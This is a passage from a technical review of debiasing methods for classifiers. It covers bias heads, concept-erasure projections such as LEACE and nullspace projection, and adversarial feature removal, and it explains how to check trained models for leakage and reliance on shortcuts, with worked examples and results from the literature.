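and adds the penalty $0.01 \sum_j (\nabla_h L_{\text{task}} \cdot l_j)^2$ to the loss. Dwivedi and colleagues describe the result as "provable invariance" to all known spurious features, but the penalty does not establish that. The gradient of the task loss shrinks whenever the classifier is confident and right. Suppose that moving along $l_j$ changes the log-odds by 2, a strong dependence. At a probability of 0.99 for the true class, the penalty is only 0.000004. Even a penalty of exactly zero would constrain the prediction near the training examples and would not remove anything from $h$.

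On the digits with two colour shortcuts, GMBM improved on BAdd by 0.5, 2.5 and 5.1 points as the bias grew stronger, reaching 74.6% in the hardest setting. Dwivedi and colleagues also built a gender-recognition task from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with sports equipment and kitchen objects as the spurious features. GMBM raised accuracy on conflicting images from BAdd's 77.8% to 83.9% for sports equipment, but only from 83.1% to 83.4% for kitchen objects.

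The comparison on CelebA is less reliable. On images that conflict with the shortcut, GMBM reached 94.5% for lipstick and 92.0% for makeup, compared with 93.0% and 91.0% for BAdd. The BAdd paper reports 95.1% and 92.7%, which would put BAdd ahead. Dwivedi and colleagues tested on a different split, where ordinary training scored two points lower. But their figures for four other methods match those in the BAdd paper to the decimal, so their table appears to mix results from two test sets.

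Shared software would reduce such problems. *VB-Mitigator* (2025), by the group behind MAVias and BAdd, provides a common framework for this reason and now includes 16 methods.

### Whether the representations are invariant

Sarridis and colleagues describe the representations from both MAVias and BAdd as invariant to the spurious features. Logit addition does not guarantee this invariance, and the papers mostly measure predictions. None of the three papers reports leakage, which would test the claim directly.

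BAdd's evaluation includes one measurement of $h$, the average cosine similarity between representations of the same test digit on ten different background colours. In the most biased setting, this rose from 0.416 with ordinary training to 0.973 with BAdd. The representation clearly depends much less on colour, but colour can still be perfectly recoverable when the similarity is near 1. For example, if the vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ represented the same digit in two colours, their cosine similarity would be 0.98, but the sign of the second number would identify the colour every time. It would also help to know how similar the representations of different digits are, since 0.973 means little if a 3 and an 8 are nearly as close.

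A plot of logits for urban cars in the training set suggests that the main classifier trained with MAVias still depends somewhat on the surroundings. Its logits fall as more of the surroundings match the car, whereas those of an ordinary network rise. Sarridis and colleagues present this as the intended effect, because it reduces the gradient from aligned images. But an invariant classifier would give similar logits whatever the surroundings, and the decline could mean that the main classifier has partly learned the shortcut in reverse. The conflicting training images may also have higher logits because they received larger gradients, so the same plot for new images would be more informative.

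Dwivedi and colleagues measured how much a classifier's predictions exaggerate the link between gender and the spurious features in the test data. GMBM reduced this score from 0.84 to 0.10 on COCO. On CelebA, GMBM scored 0.35, only slightly below the 0.37 from ordinary training, and they acknowledge that gender remains partly entangled with makeup on that dataset.

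## How these methods remove signal the task needs

A bias head that removes too little information leaves the shortcut in place, but if it removes too much, it also removes core features, and the classifier can end up worse than after ordinary training. Most of this damage happens because the core and spurious features are correlated, so each predicts the other. If the background predicts the bird, for example, features of the bird also help the bias head predict the background, and the method can remove them along with the background features.

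### Entanglement in numbers

Let $y$ and $b$ each be +1 (waterbird, water) or −1 (landbird, land), and let them agree in 90% of training examples. Suppose the representation has one coordinate for each:

$$h = (y + \varepsilon_1,\; b + \varepsilon_2),$$

where the two noise terms are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Bird and background could hardly be easier to tell apart.

To find the direction that encodes the background, an engineer might compute the covariance of $h$ with $b$. It is 1 for the background coordinate. For the bird coordinate it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because the bird usually matches the background. The direction to remove is therefore (0.8, 1), which includes much of the bird. Projecting it out leaves a single number:

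$$\frac{h_1 - 0.8\,h_2}{\sqrt{1.64}} \;=\; 0.78\,y - 0.62\,b + \text{noise}.$$

In training this number is uncorrelated with $b$, because the bird's contribution of 0.78 × 0.8 cancels the −0.62. Once backgrounds stop matching birds, nothing cancels the −0.62, and the classifier treats water as evidence against a waterbird. On test data with equal numbers of every combination, the accuracies are:

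| Linear classifier | Aligned | Conflicting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discriminant | 91% | 64% | 78% |
| After projecting out (0.8, 1) | 56% | 92% | 74% |
| Core coordinate alone | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The projection lowers both average and worst-group accuracy, and the worst group is now one where the spurious feature matches the label. Accuracy on the training distribution is 60%, about the maximum possible under marginal invariance when the feature matches the label in 90% of examples.

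Iterative nullspace projection can do even worse. A linear discriminant trained to predict the background gives the two coordinates weights of 0.59 and 1. Projecting out that direction leaves one number, which still predicts the background correctly 58% of the time in training. A second round therefore removes that number too, leaving the bird classifier with no input.

Estimating the direction within each class fixes this problem. Among waterbirds, the bird coordinate varies only through noise and has no covariance with the background, so the direction is (0, 0.36). Balanced data gives (0, 1). In both cases, the projection removes only the background coordinate and the classifier reaches 84%.

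Real data makes this harder, because the estimate within a class depends on the rare conflicting examples. In Waterbirds, the average representation of a waterbird on land comes from 56 photographs, so its standard error is about 0.13 standard deviations in each of the 2,048 coordinates of a ResNet-50 representation.

### Why a probe learns core features

In the example, using the bird raises accuracy at predicting the background from 84% to 89%, so a good predictor will use it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that the probe, the auxiliary classifier that predicts $b$, can use core features even when they don't improve its accuracy. The proof assumes that core and spurious features have separate coordinates, and that the spurious coordinates alone identify $b$ perfectly. It also assumes that the probe is linear and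 maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains for long enough.

A clean probe uses only the spurious coordinates. Their result is that if the core features also separate the values of $b$ among the examples nearest its boundary, the trained probe will give the core features some weight. For instance, suppose the water photographs have (bird, background) coordinates of (1, 1) and (−1, 2), and the land photographs have the same coordinates with the signs reversed. A probe that uses only the background has a margin of 1. A probe that weights bird and background in the ratio 1 to 2 also classifies every photograph correctly, but its margin is 1.34, because the bird coordinate moves the photographs nearest the boundary farther from it.

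In nullspace projection, the first round either mixes core and spurious features in a way that later rounds cannot undo, or damages the core features while leaving the spurious ones intact. Later rounds shrink the representation further and can eventually reduce it to zero.

Kumar and colleagues study adversarial removal using a trainable linear layer on top of a frozen representation. They prove that some version of this layer keeps part of $b$, yet leaves the adversary exactly as inaccurate as the ideal layer would and gives the main classifier a larger margin. Under further assumptions about the hardest examples, this flawed layer also scores better on the full adversarial objective. An adversary that performs at chance is therefore poor evidence that the encoder has removed the right information.

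#### Tests on clean classifiers

Kumar and colleagues then ran experiments without these assumptions. They trained clean classifiers on data in which the spurious feature had only one value, so that the classifiers had no reason to use it. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier almost unchanged. They applied nullspace projection with the task head frozen and varied the correlation in the data that the projection used:

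| Task | Spurious feature | Final accuracy when the two correlate |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction in MNLI | Negation words | Chance |
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Author's gender | Below 60% |
| Sentiment of a tweet | Author's race | Below 60% |
| Whether a synthetic sentence contains a number word | Sentence length | Chance |

On the synthetic sentences, task accuracy fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. Stopping early was also unsafe, because with an 80% match, changing the sentence length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points by the time task accuracy began to fall, more than it did in the original classifier.

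This test is severe because the head stays frozen, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues recommend retraining the last layer after the projection. Retraining would help a head adapt to mixed features but could not restore deleted ones.

Adversarial training did little better. It reduced reliance on negation in MNLI but did not come close to eliminating it, and it made no significant difference on the two tweet tasks. On the synthetic sentences, the classifier did not rely on length after ordinary training but relied on it somewhat after adversarial training. An adversary also made a clean MNLI classifier start using negation.

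These methods remove useful signal partly because of the adversary's target. Kumar and colleagues point out that core features alone still predict $b$ correctly about as often as the label and the spurious feature match. In the worked example, the noisy bird coordinate alone predicts the background correctly 77% of the time, so an adversary that pushes this accuracy towards 50% has to remove information about the bird.

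The "spuriousness score", $|1 - A/A^*|$, measures reliance on the shortcut, where $A$ is the classifier's accuracy on conflicting examples and $A^*$ is that of a clean classifier. In the worked example, the projection lowers the score from 0.24 for the ordinary discriminant to 0.09 but makes the classifier worse, so the score needs to be read alongside accuracy on aligned examples.

### Separating the two kinds of feature

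The reversal in the worked example also occurs with real images. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) applied nullspace projection, LEACE and the related method RLACE to Waterbirds in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. The resulting classifiers did much worse on common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on rare ones.

Holstege and colleagues' remedy jointly fits a direction for the label and a direction for $b$, and requires the two to be perpendicular. It removes a direction only if that direction predicts $b$ better than chance and better than it predicts the label. Nullspace projection doesn't make the comparison with the label. The method beat the alternatives on Waterbirds and CelebA, especially with strong correlations, but it too lost accuracy as the correlation grew. On MNLI, with "!!" as the spurious feature,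 it only matched LEACE and RLACE. When they started from a clean BERT model, though, it was the only method that did no harm.

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) asked whether full knowledge of the background is enough to remove it from a frozen representation. They scored each coordinate by how much it depended on pixels inside the bird's outline compared with those outside it. Keeping only the 100 most bird-focused coordinates of a ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.2% to 67.7%. The gain disappeared when they randomly rotated the representation, so it depended on individual coordinates that happened to specialise. With DINOv2, selecting coordinates this way lowered accuracy, apparently because most of them mixed bird and background.

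They then trained a linear encoder that splits the representation into three parts: one that predicts the bird, one that predicts the background, and one that holds whatever else is needed to reconstruct the original representation. A penalty discourages dependence between the bird and background parts. They repeated photographs from the rare groups in the training data until all four groups were equally common. In the skewed data, bird and background are dependent, so the same penalty would have damaged one of those two parts.

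| Input to the linear classifier (ResNet-50) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole representation | 60.2% |
| 100 most bird-focused coordinates | 67.7% |
| Bird part of the encoding | 78.7% |
| 20 main directions of the bird part | 81.7% |
| Whole representation, trained on balanced backgrounds | 82.9% |

The last row comes from classifiers trained on part of the test set and gives a rough upper limit. The representation evidently already contained the bird features, and a linear method could recover nearly all of their predictive value. The table has no classifier trained on the repeated photographs without the encoder, so some of the gain may come from the balancing alone.

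#### Choosing the direction and choosing the projection

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that choosing a projection that changes the representations less often doesn't reduce the damage. If two projections remove the same directions, and the engineer refits a linear head without regularisation after each, the two heads make identical predictions, so the loss depends only on which directions the projection removes.

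*LEACE* illustrates this with a small example. Let $h = (u,\ u + b)$, where $u$ and $b$ are independent and each is +1 or −1. Setting the second coordinate to zero and replacing it with $u$ both remove $b$ and keep $u$, but the first changes $h$ by a mean squared distance of 2 and the second by only 1.

The choice of projection does matter if the head stays frozen or is refitted with regularisation. Holstege and colleagues recommend SPLICE, the covariance-preserving projection mentioned earlier, for those cases. After regularised refitting, SPLICE gave better average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE on biographies and toxic comments when the label and the removed feature were strongly correlated.

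#### How much to remove

*MUtE* (2026) notes that a constant representation is also independent of $b$. Only the task loss therefore keeps the core features in the representation, and it cannot do so if the adversary or penalty is too strong.

The damage can be gradual. In simulations, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) steadily strengthened the link between the erased feature and one useful coordinate. That coordinate became harder to recover as the link grew, while the coordinates unrelated to the erased feature stayed almost intact. On the biographies, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* found that removing more dimensions beyond a certain point hid gender only slightly better and significantly reduced accuracy on the main task.

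*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that erasure reduces task performance less on the better-separated representations of more capable models. Trying a stronger pretrained encoder may therefore help more than tuning the removal method.

### Bias heads that can do the task

Logit addition can also keep the main classifier from learning core features if the bias-only model receives them as input. Suppose two independent coordinates, shape and plumage, carry information about the bird, and each is as noisy as the bird coordinate in the worked example. A classifier that uses both is right 92% of the time. If the bias-only model receives plumage as well as background, learning plumage does not lower the main classifier's training loss, and its accuracy after training is 84%. Projection has the same weakness, as HEX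 showed when its second branch received the whole image.

When the bias model's input can't be restricted, one can instead train the bias model not to represent the task label. *Fairness-aware Vision Transformer via Debiased Self-Attention* (Qiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to combine. The bias model has two heads. One learns to predict a sensitive attribute, such as gender. The other predicts the task label, such as hair colour, and its reversed gradient discourages the encoder from representing that label.

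One method uses an auxiliary model to find the image patches that matter most for gender and least for hair colour, then alters those patches. The main classifier trains on the original and altered images, with a penalty that keeps its attention similar on both. The method does not add the auxiliary model's logits to the main classifier's.

On CelebA, accuracy rose from 90.25% to 90.95%, and the average gap between men's and women's error rates fell from 0.276 to 0.256. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.6%, but always answering "landbird" would score 77% at the training set's class frequencies, so those networks are too weak to support much of a conclusion. The ablations in the main text don't include a bias model trained without the forgetting term, so the term's contribution is unknown.

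Making the bias model forget the label also fails to separate the label cleanly from $b$ when the two are correlated. In the worked example, projecting out the direction that covaries with the label leaves $0.78\,b - 0.62\,y$ plus noise, so the bias model would still depend on the bird, but with the opposite sign. It would be better to make the model forget the label among examples with the same value of $b$, which again requires some conflicting examples.

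### Relevant features marked as irrelevant

A well-trained bias head can still remove signal the task needs if it is given the wrong description of the bias. This is likely when the description is generated automatically. MAVias, for example, sent its bias head tags that were relevant to the task.

Qiang and colleagues' results show how the damage can grow with the amount removed:

| Patches altered, out of 196 | Accuracy on CelebA | Gap in error rates |
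|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.61% | 0.295 |
| 3 | 90.95% | 0.256 |
| 5 | 88.55% | 0.278 |

Altering five patches instead of three lowered accuracy by 2.4 points without making the classifier fairer. Qiang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a greater risk of covering features the task needs.

The description can also be too broad. "Gender" covers both the stereotype that plumbers are men and the fact that a waitress is a woman. Holstege and colleagues (2025) tried to remove only the stereotype from the last layer of three Llama language models. They measured the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a profession's stereotypical or factual association with men rises by one unit. A factor of 1 means the association has no influence.

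| Model | Stereotype, original | LEACE | SPLICE | Fact, original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

LEACE weakened the factual influence in all three models, most of all in Llama 3, where it fell by more than half. SPLICE preserved more of the factual influence, raising it well above its starting value in the Llama 2 models but still reducing it in Llama 3. Both methods also lowered the stereotype value to slightly below 1, which indicates a weak stereotype in the opposite direction.

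### Accuracy lost on aligned examples

Losing the shortcut lowers accuracy on aligned examples, and this expected loss is hard to tell from damage to the core features. *Gradient Based Activations for Accurate Bias-Free Learning* (Kurmi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem on CIFAR-10S, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. In training, 95% of the images are in colour for five of the classes and in greyscale for the other five.

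| Method | Aligned | Conflicting | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.75% | 82.30% | 88.43% |
| Gradient reversal | 86.98% | 86.61% | 86.80% |
| Gradient reversal with masking | 91.95% | 92.05% | 92.00% |
| Separate classifiers for colour and greyscale | 92.38% | 91.86% | 92.12% |

Gradient reversal nearly closed the accuracy gap between aligned and conflicting images, but its mean accuracy was lower than with ordinary training. Two other methods reached about 92% on both kinds of image, so most of the lost accuracy was avoidable.

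Kurmi and colleagues trace the loss to the adversary, which had learned to predict whether an image was in colour partly from the object it showed. The adversary did worse than chance on conflicting images, where the object suggests the wrong answer. The reversed gradient therefore discouraged the encoder from representing the object.

The masking method uses the adversary's gradients to decide which features the main classifier receives. When the adversary predicts the colour correctly, the method zeroes the features that supported the prediction. When the prediction is wrong, those features probably describe the object, so the method keeps them and zeroes the ones that counted against the prediction. Always zeroing the supporting features gave a mean of 91.32%, so most of the improvement does not depend on treating the two cases differently.

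The benefit is less clear on CelebA. With heavy makeup as the label and gender as the spurious feature, masking raised accuracy on conflicting portraits from the adversary's 33.8% to 49.8% but lowered it on aligned ones from 92.1% to 81.5%. Without a reference classifier that ignores gender, we can't tell how much of that ten-point loss comes from removing the shortcut.

#### Learning from fewer examples

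Logit addition leaves the features of aligned examples unchanged but shrinks their gradients. If a bias-only model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the bird class that matches the background, the 240 conflicting Waterbirds photographs contribute as much total gradient towards core features at the start of training as the 4,555 aligned ones.

A standard way to express this is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If the shortcut is right for a share $p$ of $N$ examples, and the bias-only model is calibrated, this comes to

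$$N_{\text{eff}} = 4\,p\,(1-p)\,N .$$

Reweighting the Waterbirds training set so that background no longer predicts bird type reduces the effective sample size from 4,795 photographs to about 911. If the background matched the bird type in 99% of photographs instead of 95%, it would be about 190. The main classifier can then overfit the few conflicting examples, or learn to oppose the bias-only model, as in the over-correction seen with the product of experts.

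Ordinary training has the same problem once the network has found the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a small network whose label depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input almost always matches the label. They prove that the network learns the third input first. The network's large margins on aligned examples, where the third input matches the label, then slow further learning and suppress the real rule. When trained on about as much data as it would need to learn the rule without the shortcut, the network is right on nearly all aligned examples and wrong on nearly all conflicting ones.

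The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink as the inputs get larger. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule when that share stays fixed. So weak gradients from aligned examples are not a reason to prefer ordinary training. Collecting more conflicting examples is the most direct remedy for either kind of training. Mixing in some of the ordinary loss also helps, but it brings back part of the reward for using the shortcut.

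### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned examples do worse than conflicting ones on balanced data | The removed direction includes core features, or the classifier has learned the shortcut in reverse | Estimate the direction within each class or on balanced data; calibrate the bias-only model |
| Task accuracy keeps falling with each round of projection | Each new probe uses what is left of the core features | Stop using repeated projection; remove one direction, and only if it predicts $b$ better than the label |
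| Removal changes a classifier that never used the feature | The probe or adversary relies on core features | Condition on the label, or constrain the predictions instead of $h$ |
| Aligned and conflicting accuracy are equal but both low | The adversary is removing features of the class | Lower its weight, condition it on the label or mask features |
| The bias-only model gets many conflicting examples right | It can do the task itself | Restrict its input, or train it to forget the label among examples with the same $b$ |
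| Errors concentrate on examples that need one particular feature | Someone marked a relevant feature as irrelevant | Review the tags or patches and narrow the description of the bias |
| Results vary between runs and conflicting examples are overfitted | Aligned examples contribute too little gradient | Add conflicting examples, or mix in some of the ordinary loss |

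## Checking the trained model

A model that uses the shortcut can also score well on ordinary test data, so useful checks of a bias head have to separate $b$ from the label. Most of these checks need examples that conflict with the bias, so it helps to set some aside before training.

### Leakage

Leakage can be measured by freezing the encoder, training a new classifier to predict $b$ from $h$, and testing it on held-out examples. This test is still needed after adversarial training, because the adversary's own accuracy can understate leakage. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) found that a new classifier could predict the attributes well above chance even when the adversary's accuracy was at chance.

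In one study, researchers trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The attribute to remove was the author's race, gender or age group, with dialect used as a proxy for race. They balanced the labels and attributes so that knowing the attribute didn't help predict the label. A new classifier could still predict race from an ordinary sentiment network with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

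With gradient reversal, the adversary's accuracy on race soon fell to around chance, and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. A new classifier of the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets as the adversary, reached 56.0%. That test used about 10,000 tweets, so the standard error is half a point and luck can't explain the result. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the new classifier reached 59.7%.

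Overfitting doesn't explain the leak either, because the tweets used to train the encoder and the adversary also leaked. New classifiers trained on 90% of those tweets predicted the attributes of the remaining 10% with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%. Most of the leak came from the recurrent part of the encoder, not the word vectors. Rare words probably contributed, since training updates them less often and the tweets whose authors' race was consistently recoverable contained rarer words.

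#### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, reversal weights from 0.5 to 5, and several adversaries at once. The table gives the lowest leakage for each approach, with the setting that produced it:

| Adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Standard (300 units, weight 1) | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
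| Larger | 56.2% (5,000 units) | 55.4% (8,000 units) | 54.3% (500 units) |
| Different weight | 56.8% (0.5) | 54.9% (1.5) | 53.2% (5) |
| Several adversaries | 54.8% (5) | 54.1% (5) | 55.7% (5) |

No approach was best for all three attributes, and the best size and weight also varied by attribute. The figures are slightly optimistic because each is the lowest of several results on the same test tweets. Stronger adversaries made training less stable. At a weight of 5, the sentiment classifier never did better than guessing, and with ten adversaries the main task could not be trained. Restarting the adversary at intervals, giving it more layers and adding dropout did not help.

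The results were worse when the attribute was a real shortcut. With race and sentiment matched in 80% of the tweets, leakage was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard one. Every larger or differently weighted adversary left more leakage than the standard one, between 62.0% and 69.4%. Five adversaries together reduced leakage to 58.6%, but task accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5%.

#### Why a defeated adversary proves little

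An adversary at chance doesn't show that the encoder's features are invariant to $b$, because invariance means that no classifier can predict $b$ from them better than chance. The encoder trains against the adversary's current weights, so it can lower the adversary's accuracy by encoding $b$ in a way those weights don't detect, as in the earlier example where it flipped the sign of the background coordinate. A new classifier can learn to predict $b$ more easily because the encoder has stopped changing and the classifier can train until it no longer improves.

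The same reasoning limits the leakage test, so it makes sense to train both a linear and a nonlinear probe, with the nonlinear one at least as large as any head that will use $h$. The scores also need to be compared with those from an ordinary encoder, which show how much leakage there was to remove, and those from an encoder with random weights, which show how much is present without any training.

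#### Balanced data for the probe

The probe's training and test data should contain every combination of label and $b$ equally often. If an encoder represented the bird perfectly and the background not at all, a probe could still predict the background correctly 95% of the time in the Waterbirds training set, by predicting "water" for waterbirds and "land" for landbirds. On balanced data, a probe on the same encoder would score 50%. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the probe's data for this reason, even when the main network's data was skewed.

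Balancing discards a lot of data. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so its largest balanced subset has 224 photographs. If half of those serve as the test set, the standard error is almost five points, and a score of 56% would be compatible with no leakage. Weighting the examples instead keeps more of the data, although the rarest group still limits the precision.

### Encoded features and used features

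A low leakage score suggests that the representation contains little recoverable information about the spurious feature, but many bias heads are not designed to remove that information. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested how such methods affect the representation. They used several methods that rely on a bias model to train BERT to classify sentence pairs. They then froze BERT and trained a linear probe to detect whether every word of the second sentence also appears in the first.

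They measured both the probe's accuracy and how easily it learns. The probe trains on a growing share of the data and predicts the next portion each time. Its total loss, converted to bits, is the length of a code for the answers. The compression is the length of a code that assumes random guessing, divided by the length of the probe's code. A value of 1 means the representation doesn't help, and higher values mean the probe needs fewer examples or makes fewer mistakes.

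| Network | Probe accuracy | Compression | HANS pairs without entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 59.7% | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 88.8% | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, trained jointly | 91.7% | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Confidence regularisation | 92.3% | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Reweighting with a small bias model | 93.6% | 4.8 | 75.3% |

All three methods made the network more robust on HANS and made word overlap easier to read from its representation. The two effects did not always increase together, since confidence regularisation made overlap easier to read than product of experts did but gave a less robust network. HANS scores also varied a lot between runs. The probing data was balanced for overlap but not for the task label, so overlap might have seemed easier to read from a network that had only become better at recognising entailment.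 Mendelson and Belinkov report that probing each label separately showed the same trends.

This may be because the network has to detect overlap to discount it. Something similar happened in the planted-token experiment, where the main classifier learned to subtract the bias-only model's output. However, robust training doesn't always increase leakage. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) used a head that predicts whether the main classifier will get an example right, and gave less weight to examples where this head was confident and correct. The representation then contained less demographic information, even though the head never received demographic labels.

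#### When the encoder will be used again

Deng and colleagues argue that high worst-group accuracy does not show that an encoder is invariant. Their main evidence is the hair-colour classifier from the opening section, which did far worse once they fitted a new head on skewed data. Training the whole network in the ordinary way for 30 more epochs on the skewed portraits had much the same effect, reducing its worst-group accuracy from 86.3% to 42.6%. Their penalty on the distance between group averages helped the new head, but with the continued training it raised the final worst-group accuracy only to 44.4%.

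Leakage is an unreliable guide to how a new head will behave. With the penalty added to group DRO, a probe identified gender with 72.2% accuracy, and a new head had a worst-group accuracy of 64.1%. With the penalty added to last-layer retraining, the probe's accuracy was lower, at 67.5%, but the new head's worst-group accuracy was only 44.4%. Anyone who expects others to fit heads on skewed data should therefore fit one and measure its worst-group accuracy. The new head's training data matters just as much. When Deng and colleagues fitted heads on balanced data, worst-group accuracy was between about 79% and 84% for every encoder.

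The same probes can also show what other information the model has lost. After the penalty was added to group DRO, accuracy at recognising lipstick, which is strongly correlated with gender in these portraits, fell from 88.4% to 67.8%. Accuracy at recognising an open mouth hardly changed, going from 74.2% to 73.9%. The loss may not matter for a hair-colour classifier, but it would for an encoder meant for other tasks.

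The choice of measure depends on what happens to the model after training:

| Use after training | Most informative check |
|---|---|
| The classifier is deployed unchanged | Accuracy per group, and predictions on altered inputs |
| Others fit new heads on skewed data | Worst-group accuracy of such a head |
| Others train the whole network further | Worst-group accuracy after further training |
| Someone receives $h$ and must not learn $b$ | Leakage under the strongest available probe |

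### Testing the predictions

#### Accuracy in every group

Accuracy per group should come with the number of examples in each group, because the smallest group often determines the headline figure. For example, *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) reports worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 38.71%, 17.74% and 3.23%, among others. These are 24, 11 and 2 divided by 62, so the group apparently contains 62 photographs. The standard error of the first figure would then be about six percentage points, so a five-point difference between two methods would mean little.

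With two known shortcuts, the groups need to cover their combinations, because testing each shortcut alone can miss the most serious failure. A linear classifier on ordinary features got 68.5% accuracy in its worst group with a conflicting background and 65.3% in its worst group with a conflicting object, but 38.7% where both conflicted.

#### Changing only the spurious feature

Group accuracies can match even if changing $b$ would alter many individual predictions, so a useful further test is to change $b$ in the inputs directly. For Waterbirds, this can be done by pasting each bird onto both land and water backgrounds and counting how often the prediction changes. The test is harder to run on text, because editing a sentence to change $b$ can also change its meaning.

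*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns as short programs, and statistical tests select those associated with a label. To test whether a classifier relies on a pattern, GPT-4o makes a small edit to remove it, the program checks that it is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label hasn't changed. The pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the classifier's average probability for the associated label by more than 0.03 and the change is statistically significant. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

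On MNLI, the method confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a similar network with more extensive pretraining. In one pattern, the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". This pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the training data, yet neither network relied on it. A correlation in the data is therefore not enough reason to build a bias head. On film reviews, none of the 13 patterns that could be tested affected BERT's predictions. Debiasing against such patterns left accuracy almost unchanged on the one review dataset where it was tried.

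The edits can change other properties of a sentence. When several patterns occur together, the method removes them all, so the measured effect may exceed that of any single pattern. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. After training with a bias head, it helps to report both the share of answers that change and the direction of the average shift. If removing the pattern raises the probability of its associated label, the classifier has probably learned to treat the pattern as evidence against that label.

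#### Cost on familiar data and variation between runs

The loss of accuracy on familiar data is easier to judge alongside the gain on conflicting examples. In Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison, the product of experts lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points and raised its accuracy on HANS by more than ten. They judged LEACE ineffective. It lowered accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points, which suggests that it removed information the task needs.

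A single training run is not enough, because scores vary between runs. In the same comparison, the best method averaged 65.0% on HANS across three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which leaves the average uncertain by about 2.6 points. A large gain can also partly reflect a weak baseline. The best method gained 12.6 points over ordinary training, but the ordinary BERT in that comparison scored only 52.4%, about ten points below the one in Clark and colleagues' experiments. The improved network was still no better than the 67.9% that Clark and colleagues had reported for the plain product.

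### Choosing settings without the test distribution

Every bias head has a setting that controls how strongly it acts, and the value that scores best on ordinary validation data often leaves the shortcut in place. Tuning on the test set, as Clark and colleagues did, gives scores that nobody could achieve in practice.

If labels for $b$ are available, the simplest solution is to hold out part of the training data, measure accuracy in each group, and choose the setting with the best worst-group accuracy. The validation set can have the same skew as the training set, because each group is measured separately. However, the small size of the rare groups is again a problem. A random sample of 1,200 Waterbirds training photographs would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and at 80% accuracy the standard error for that group would be 11 percentage points. Better options are to put more of the conflicting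 examples in the validation set or to use the mean of the group accuracies, which is less noisy.

The choice of checkpoint needs the same care. Deng and colleagues report an extreme case from a single run with a strong penalty, where the checkpoint with the best average accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, while the one selected by worst-group accuracy reached 73.9%. A bad result may therefore be due more to when training stopped than to the method.

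Without labels for $b$, one can limit how much accuracy the method may lose. Orgad and Belinkov chose the strongest setting that kept at least 95% of the best accuracy on the task. For a BERT sentiment classifier, their method lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 76.1% and the gap in true positive rates between two dialects from 0.267 to 0.240. When the head received dialect labels instead, the gap fell to 0.124 at about the same accuracy. When the task was predicting occupations from biographies, the method without labels lowered BERT's accuracy by 3.8 points and did not change the gap between men and women, though other fairness measures improved.

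A fixed limit can also exclude the best classifier. In the earlier example with one noisy coordinate for the bird and one for the background, if the two match in 95% of training examples, the ordinary discriminant scores 90% on data like the training set. A classifier that uses only the bird scores 84%, which is 93% of the best accuracy, so the rule would reject it even though it doesn't rely on the background. A reasonable limit depends on how much the shortcut contributes to accuracy, which has to be estimated from knowledge of the data.

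Methods that train without labels may still need them at this stage. Just Train Twice, for example, trains an ordinary network, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first network misclassified. Orgad and Belinkov point out that it needs demographic labels to choose its settings, so comparing it with a method that never uses them is not quite fair.

### Comparing with simpler remedies

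A bias head adds a module, at least one setting and often a second training run. An engineer should first try methods that use the same information more directly, such as giving rare groups more weight in the loss, group DRO, or retraining the last layer on balanced data, which takes little computation.

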